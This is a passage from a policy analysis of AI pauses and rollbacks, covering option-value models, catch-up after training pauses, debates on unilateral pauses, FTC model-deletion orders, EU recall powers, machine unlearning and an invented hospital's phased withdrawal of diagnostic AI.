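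If adoption is irreversible, use in the second period cannot be lower than in the first. The expected value is then

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The first term is the average gain or loss from use. The second is the value of learning, which is zero at both extremes. With no use, nobody learns anything, and with full use, nobody can act on what they learn. With these numbers, V is highest at

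x = 1/2 + (1 − 3μ)/(3.6μ)

Full use is best when the probability μ is 0.21 or lower. As μ rises from there, the best level of use falls, reaching about 0.41 when μ is 0.375. At that point even the best trial has an expected value of zero, and if μ is any higher, the government should not start.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Best first-period use if reversible | Best first-period use if irreversible |
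|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All |
| 30% | All | 59% |
| 35% | All | 46% |
| 40% | All | None |
| 50% | None | None |

These cut-offs follow from the expected values in Gans's January 2024 draft, but two of the draft's printed formulas don't match those values. One has d − δb where the derivation gives d + δb, and would allow full reversible use up to a probability of 0.90. The other would allow some irreversible use up to a probability of 0.42, at which every trial loses on average. In the version published in 2025, Gans keeps the general conclusion that learning from use favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible.

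An AI system with a 40% chance of causing harm should be used fully if people can withdraw it and not at all if they can't. Hosting a model is nearly reversible, while publishing its weights is nearly irreversible, so a government could reasonably allow the first and ban the second. Even hosting isn't fully reversible, because the company can switch the model off but can't restore the lessons that pupils lost by using it.

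Gans also assumes that full use reveals any harm within one period, but many harms take longer to appear. The losses in the Chinese entrance exams took about two years to develop fully, and a shortage of senior staff might take ten. If full use had only a 50% chance of revealing the harm in time, the cut-off for reversible use would fall from 0.49 to 0.40. The argument for going ahead in order to learn is therefore weaker when harms are slow, and slow harms are often the ones that last.

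The two models disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, describes the reason for a pause as learning about harms while it lasts. A pause without a research programme gives up benefits, and people learn little from it. Gans accepts that tests before release work well for products such as drugs, but expects them to miss what happens when millions of people change their behaviour. For example, nobody could have learned from a small trial that programmers would stop asking one another questions in public.

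Limited trials, as a middle option between full use and a ban, could still catch faster harms. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary, Gans recommends small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then decide after any trial whether to release or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each developer really expects.

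Much of the evidence about what happens when AI use stops comes from Italy's four-week ban, which nobody planned as research. If a few hospitals or school districts agreed to stop using AI for a term while similar ones kept using it, researchers could measure how fast skills return. This would cost far less than a national deployment halt, and the results would show which harms make a longer halt worthwhile.

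Neither model suits the entrenched power described in the previous section. Gans leaves out concentration of power because he doubts that learning would help much with it. Both models also have a single planner who acts on what it learns, but a government that benefits from AI surveillance may continue it even after learning that it is harmful.

### Catch-up after a pause

A training pause delays new models by less than its own length if progress builds up in the meantime. Even if everyone follows the rules, factories keep making chips, and researchers keep finding better methods that they cannot yet try at the largest scale. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these chips and methods at once.

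How much would build up depends on what the pause covers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers were using four to five times as much computation each year to train leading models, and that better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. If those rates still held and a model's abilities depended only on the combined effect of computation and methods, computation would account for about 59% of progress and methods for about 41%.

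| What continues during a two-year pause | Progress that builds up | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips and research on methods | 2 years' worth | None |
| Growth in chips only | 1.2 years' worth | 0.8 years |
| Research on methods only | 0.8 years' worth | 1.2 years |
| Neither | None | 2 years |

The top row is too pessimistic, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train on them, and researchers need some large experiments to find out which methods work. The bottom row is too optimistic, because nobody can stop people from having ideas. A two-year training pause would probably delay more capable models by between a few months and a year and a half.

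Progress after the pause could also be dangerously fast. If developers made 1.2 years' worth of progress in four months, evaluators would have four months to test systems they would otherwise have had more than a year to study. Nuclear testing is a partial precedent. Countries carried out 116 tests in 1958, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing late that year. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the world total for 1962 was 178. Regulators could spread out the catch-up by raising the limit on training gradually instead of removing it all at once.

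Better methods also weaken a pause while it is in force. Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on methods is much harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes the rules becomes more and more useful. At Epoch's rate of improvement, after four years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow a model that would have taken 64 times as many operations at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold abilities steady, and smaller training runs are easier to hide.

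Even if AI development catches up after a pause, what people achieved during the pause remains. Software that maintainers patched stays patched, and a method for detecting deception in AI models still works when training resumes. Such work matters most for dangers that depend on how capable AI is, where it accounts for most of the value of a pause. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe when AI reaches a certain level of capability, postponing that level by two years reduces the expected loss by only about 6% at a 3% annual discount rate. If safety work during those two years lowered the chance to 7%, it would reduce the expected loss by a further 30%.

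### Whether development would restart

A pause keeps a choice open only if people can end it. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

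A pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), takes the opposite view. It attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Chips improve with the wider economy, but investment depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors might not return, and AI would enter a "winter" in which only the slow improvement of chips drove progress.

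In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut most of its support for AI, and large-scale public funding returned only in 1983. Those cuts came because AI had disappointed people, whereas a pause would halt development of a technology with more than a billion users, whose existing models would still earn money. Investors would probably demand a higher return for the risk of another pause, which could slow the recovery in funding without preventing it.

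The greater threat to a restart is political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors for a planned three months. That summer its parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, and those reactors never reopened. An AI pause could also become permanent if people who feared for their jobs or disliked AI joined those who had wanted only a temporary stop. Nobody can prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a rule requiring proof could keep a pause in force for decades. AI development might also catch up suddenly once the pause ended, which would be another reason to extend it.

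Unlike Germany's nuclear moratorium, some moratoriums have ended. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. They met at Asilomar in California the next February, agreed on safeguards and resumed work. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 after adopting a review procedure. In both cases, researchers wanted to resume, and officials could say which precautions would be enough. Germany, by contrast, already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and an earlier plan to phase out its reactors.

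Even a small risk that a halt becomes permanent matters if AI's benefits are large. If the benefits lost in a one-year halt are counted as 1 and the discount rate r is 3%, a 5% chance that the halt never ends raises the expected loss by about 1.6, more than doubling it. A 5% chance that the halt lasts twenty years raises it by about 0.7. Both figures are likely too low, because the benefits would probably grow over time.

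Grace considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. The LessWrong essay argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone now alive would die anyway. The disagreement is partly about values. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can accept a delay of decades, but that would be too long for someone who hopes AI will cure ageing in time for people now living.

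The fear that a pause would never end is also hard to reconcile with the fear that it would not hold. As training a powerful model gets cheaper, restarting becomes easier and a ban becomes harder to enforce. A government determined to keep the ban would need to monitor more and more computers and researchers, and its surveillance powers could outlast the ban. That is a reason to write the conditions for ending a pause into the law that starts it. An expiry date alone is weak protection because legislators can keep extending it, as Congress repeatedly did with the Patriot Act.

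Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, distinguishes between stopping all progress and running a system that can also approve further steps. Stopping is simpler, because approval would require countries that distrust one another to evaluate each other's models, which would be very hard without sharing secrets. But an agreement that can only stop development includes no process for resuming it.

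Carlsmith makes a stronger case for building the ability to stop, which he calls "building the brakes", than for stopping immediately. This includes keeping track of chips, verifying what others are training and agreeing on who decides. In Arrow and Fisher's terms, it creates an option without committing anyone to use it. Carlsmith's main worries are that international restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls the remaining AI projects, and that democracies could give up ground to authoritarian states.

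### Pausing early or at the last moment

Many people who favour a pause want to save it for later. Grace (2026), in *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, lists their reasons. More advanced AI could help with safety research during the pause, there might be only enough political support for one attempt, and an early pause could provoke a backlash if no danger appeared. These people also think current models are not yet dangerous enough.

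She answers that nobody can stop development at an exact moment. A first pause would create the means to carry out a second and show the public that governments can control AI. She adds that it will be very late to begin by the time everyone is confident that models are dangerous.

Grace's point about timing is strong for an international pause. Talks on a nuclear test ban began in October 1958 but did not produce a treaty until August 1963. If an AI agreement took even two years, "the last moment" to start negotiating would be two years before the pause was needed. A government can act much faster at home, as the U.S. order against two of Anthropic's models showed in June 2026. That order stopped use of the models but not the company's training, and commenters on Grace's essay objected that such a halt reduces outside scrutiny of what a company develops internally.

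Her claim that practice makes a second pause easier is less certain. Another commenter replied that COVID-19 lockdowns may have made people less willing to accept such measures again. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since a training pause would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown did. But if the first pause did no visible good, opponents could use that to argue against the next one.

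A company that pauses without an agreement can do so only until its rivals catch up, so a six-month lead allows a six-month pause. If AI at the end of the race made safety research three times as fast, a six-month pause at that point would achieve as much as eighteen months of research at today's speed. But if the company had less than a one-in-three chance of recognising the right moment and stopping in time, pausing now would achieve more on average.

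The writer Scott Alexander defended saving the lead in *Against SURA*, an essay from autumn 2026. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies, employees and countries must stop work on dangerous AI whatever others do. Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone joins. His second, according to a later explanation quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the companies most concerned with safety. Under this fallback, which he calls Plan C, those companies would stay ahead until AI was about to become truly dangerous, then use the time their lead gave them to make it safe.

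In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that saving a pause for the end is much the same as an openly nationalist race. In both, people who believe they are the good ones build dangerous AI as fast as they can so that others don't get there first. Buterin thinks people should act in ways that would still be good if everyone acted that way. If every leading company saved its pause for the end, all of them would race until then, and each would have less time.

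Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance would then rest on the fallback. But he doubts that unilateral stops would usually harm the fallback. He expects reasonable stops to help slightly even if the race continues, though he is unsure.

### Pauses by one company

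Alexander's argument works best against a company that stops for good and dismisses its researchers. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes a more limited pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). One leading company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, or all its research on making models more capable. It would move the staff to safety research and products, invite other companies and governments to join, and resume training if they didn't.

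A company that pauses alone can define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is far simpler than writing a definition that fits every developer. Alexander had assumed it would be easier to persuade companies to promise to pause only if others did. Irving replies that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, which companies seldom do.

A company that stops for two months to get others to follow risks losing two months of its lead. If others do follow and the general pause lasts two years, everyone gains 24 months. A company that values a month of general pause as highly as a month of its own lead should try if it sees at least an 8% chance of success. Nobody knows whether the real chance is above that, though the heads of leading companies are more open to slowing down than they were in 2023.

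Like any training pause, Irving's plan would do little about the harms people report now. With more staff working on products, the company might even sell its existing models to more people.

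## Deciding what to undo after a halt

Harm that remains after a halt can be undone only by a rollback, which is worth its cost only if the harm would otherwise last. At the 3% discount rate used for the cost of delay, one unit of permanent harm does 33 units of damage in total, while one unit with a half-life of a year does 1.4. A repair that costs 5 per unit of harm is therefore worthwhile for permanent harm but not for harm with a one-year half-life.

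Governments can already order some repairs, but lawmakers wrote these powers with single companies in mind.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used to make companies delete unlawfully collected data but let them keep the models they had trained on it. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the change to 2019, when the FTC ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete its algorithms as well as the data.

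Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and trained face recognition on its customers' pictures. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about this and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model developed even partly from users' faces. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion to the FTC in a statement made under penalty of perjury. The FTC could demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer, but the order did not require anyone to inspect the company's computers.

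The public could check even less. World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* reports that the FTC promised to publish the company's report after the Forum asked about it. In that report, Paravision, formerly Everalbum, covers the deletions in one sentence, saying it confirmed them to the FTC on time. The company was still selling face recognition technology, which it trained on public datasets, purchased images and photos of consenting employees, and which it said ranked among the best in the world. The order removed particular models but left the company able to make others.

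The order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, may not have removed any algorithms. Its subsidiary Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In March 2022 the companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million, according to the FTC. But *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that nobody had accused Kurbo of training an algorithm on the data.

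The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC announced a settlement that banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and made it delete the images and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete what they had received. According to HIPAA Journal, it had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos and 60 days to find and instruct those companies. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year. Outside assessors had to review the company's data security, but such a review does not confirm that a deleted model is gone.

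The FTC's order against Rite Aid combined a ban on use with a rollback, and the ban probably did more to protect customers, because they had been harmed by staff acting on bad matches. According to the FTC, Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban could only prevent it from starting again, but it would have done that even if the company had kept the algorithms. Lee (2026) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that deletion is often the wrong remedy when the harm comes from how people use a model rather than how they made it. Neither measure helps customers whom staff had already accused of theft in front of their families.

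Deletion can also come years late. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai, in breach of OkCupid's privacy policy. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and that it has also deleted the models trained on them. Deleting the models cannot undo any harm they did in those twelve years.

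Wilf-Townsend mainly objects that the remedy need not be proportionate to the violation. Under what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, a company must destroy a model if any part of its training data was unlawful, however little that part contributed. The rule was tolerable for a photo app, but The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of every OpenAI language model trained on its articles. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, who would suffer from the deletion and whether a narrower remedy would work. The FTC has sometimes allowed exceptions, as in its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring, which excused deletions that were "technically infeasible".

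### Recall under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator can act against a model even if no unlawful data is involved. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply and recall as getting a system back from users or disabling it. The Commission has had its Article 93 powers since 2 August 2026. Although these are requests, a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

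The procedure allows negotiation. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting anything. If the provider offers to address a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would also let the Commission inspect weights, source code and the computers that host a model. With that access, inspectors could verify much more than they could from a sworn statement.

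Recall would work well for a hosted model, but it could not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

### Making a model forget

Deleting the text a model was trained on does not change the model's weights, which can contain whole passages of that text. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. A model trained on data about one group of people can also predict the health or religion of others who were not in the data.

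The reliable way to remove the influence of some data is to retrain the model without it. Developers can reduce the amount of retraining by preparing in advance. IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement* describes splitting the data into parts, training a small model on each and combining the results, so that a deletion requires retraining only the models that used the data. This helps less as requests accumulate. With 20 parts, one person's request means retraining 5% of the system. Ten requests, spread at random, affect about eight parts on average, and a hundred affect nearly all of them.

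Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch, by adjusting its weights. Experiments in 2024 suggested that most methods hid knowledge instead of removing it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest, where accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. When the researchers rounded the weights, a routine way to fit a model on a small computer, the figure rose to 83%.

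Two results from 2025 were more encouraging. Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a new, partly randomised model to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model acquired the wanted abilities but much less of the hidden knowledge. That knowledge was about as hard to recover as after full retraining, and the method took 60% to 80% as much computation. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the data before training. Extensive attempts to train the knowledge into their models failed, but the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Both teams worked with models far smaller than the leading ones.

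How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. If only the developer can change them, hiding dangerous knowledge and monitoring users may be enough. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can undo the hiding, or simply keep the version from before the unlearning.

### Returning to an earlier level of capability

A capability rollback would limit AI to what it could do at some earlier date, such as the end of 2024. Most proposals only try to prevent further advances. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would roll back some existing capabilities if courts applied its ban on possessing "precursor" systems literally. In a March 2023 article for Time, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and called for shutting down all large computing clusters, which would have taken the biggest hosted models offline. He also wanted a cap on the computing power used for training, to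 be lowered over the years as methods improved.

That cap would have to be very low. If Epoch AI's 2024 estimates still hold, the largest training runs use about 20 times as much computation as those of two years earlier, and better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to an eighth. Suppose today's largest run takes 160 units of computation. The largest run of two years ago took 8, and a developer using today's methods could match its result with 1. Holding AI at the level of two years ago would therefore mean banning any run larger than 1/160 of today's largest, and many more organisations can afford runs of that size.

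Models already trained would have to go too, and they are in many hands.

| What would have to go | Who has it | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Access to hosted models | A few companies | Try to use the service |
| Developers' own copies of the weights | The same companies and their cloud suppliers | Inspections, access logs and whistleblowers, none of which can rule out a hidden copy |
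| Downloaded weights | Anyone who kept the file | No practical way |
| Models trained on a stronger model's answers | Many companies and hobbyists | Training records, if they are honest |
| Large clusters of chips | Data-centre owners | Sales records, site visits and power use |
| Knowledge of better methods | Researchers everywhere | No practical way |

The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 was a small rollback of the kind in the table's top row. It took effect within hours, and any customer could confirm it. Anthropic objected that other companies' public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. If so, the suspension hardly reduced the capability available to attackers. Anthropic also kept the weights, so it could restore the service as soon as the government allowed it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models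 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, so the lasting result was a new check on later models.

Proving that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights is much harder. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and international inspectors later compared its production records with the uranium that was left. This worked because uranium in a hidden bomb would have been missing from the stock. Copying weights, however, leaves the original file intact, and a model with a trillion weights can fit on a portable drive.

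Governments may be able to verify a rollback of large-scale AI use, because serving a very large model to millions of people takes data centres full of chips, which they can find and visit. They could not verify that the last copy of a model had been deleted. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* concludes that states could not trust one another to restrain AI, because nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. That conclusion is right about possessing models but too pessimistic about using them at scale.

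### The order of repair

Repairs compete for the same money and people, and some destroy what others need. Deleting a faulty model at once, for example, could prevent investigators from finding out which of its past decisions were wrong. The Everalbum order allowed for this by letting the company keep material that the law required as evidence. A sensible sequence is:

1. Stop releases that nobody can recall. This applies mainly to model weights, which reappear after hosts remove them. A developer can publish a withheld file next year, so waiting keeps both choices open.
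2. Keep running the tools that repair needs, such as those that find and patch software flaws. The exemption should name each tool and say when it ends, because "safety work" could describe most of what an AI company does.
3. Withdraw critical uses in stages, as fast as people can take over the work. Drills without AI show how fast that is. If the AI is itself making dangerous mistakes, though, it has to stop at once, even if that means a backlog.
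4. Pay for repair where a threshold may have been crossed. Close to a tipping point, a small effort now can replace a very large one later. A profession with a few teachers left should come before a larger loss that is stable.
5. Measure the results against a baseline from before the halt. Someone has to record that baseline before any of the other steps begin, since nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

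### An invented hospital

Suppose a government announces on 1 February 2027 that hospitals must stop using AI for diagnosis. They have to begin on 1 April but may phase it out in stages. All dates and figures for the hospital below are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The hospital's radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, report on 400 scans a day. One radiologist can read 40 a day when AI drafts the reports and 20 without it. The hospital had 20 radiologists before it bought the system and now has ten. If it switched the AI off overnight, they could read only half the scans, and in four working days the number of unread scans would reach 800, the most the hospital considers safe.

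The hospital had planned a 15 February release of a model trained on its own patients' scans. It cancels the release because the model might reveal something about those patients, and nobody could recall it once it was published.

**Repair tools.** A review has found that the AI missed some small lung tumours, and 6,000 old scans need a second look. A retired radiologist agrees to reread 20 a day, which will take 300 working days, until about June 2028. The hospital gets an exemption for a different AI tool that sorts the scans by how likely they are to contain a missed tumour, so she can read the most suspicious fifth by the end of June 2027. The supplier keeps a locked copy of the faulty system until she finishes, in case doctors need to know why it missed something, and then deletes it.

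The hospital withdraws the AI in stages. It hires two radiologists a month from 1 April, and each new hire lets it move 40 scans a day to unaided reading without creating a backlog.

| Date | Radiologists | Scans a day read without AI | Type of scan added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | 12 | 80 | Arms and legs |
| 1 May | 14 | 160 | Joints and spine |
| 1 June | 16 | 240 | Routine chest scans |
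| 1 July | 18 | 320 | Cancer follow-up |
| 1 August | 20 | 400 | Emergencies |

Scans of arms and legs come first because a patient with a missed fracture usually comes back in pain within days, while doctors can still treat it. Emergency scans come last because an hour's delay can kill a stroke patient. Each stage goes ahead only if fewer than 800 scans are waiting.

The timetable could easily slip. If other hospitals are also recruiting and this hospital finds only one radiologist a month, it will finish in January 2028. If its doctors are out of practice and each read 16 scans a day instead of 20, it will need 25 radiologists and finish in November 2027, even if it hires two a month.

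**Repair near a threshold.** Only two of the radiologists have taught beginners to read scans without AI, and each can supervise three trainees. One plans to retire in December 2027 and the other a year later, which would leave the hospital with nobody to train their replacements. The hospital therefore pays both to stay until 2030 and teach four younger colleagues to supervise. This costs less than almost anything else on the list, and it might no longer be possible at any price by 2029.

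As a baseline, each of the ten radiologists reads a set of old scans without AI in February, before anything changes. The set includes 50 cancers that later tests confirmed, and on average the radiologists find 82% of them. Their predecessors found 88% of the same cancers in 2024, before the hospital used AI. With 500 readings, the February figure could be off by about three percentage points.

The same ten doctors take an equally difficult test with new scans in February 2028. If they score 88%, six months of fully unaided work has probably restored what they had lost. If they still score 82%, practice alone has not been enough, and the hospital should pay for training. If the hospital had skipped the February 2027 test, it might have blamed the 82% on the hurried withdrawal and asked for the AI back.
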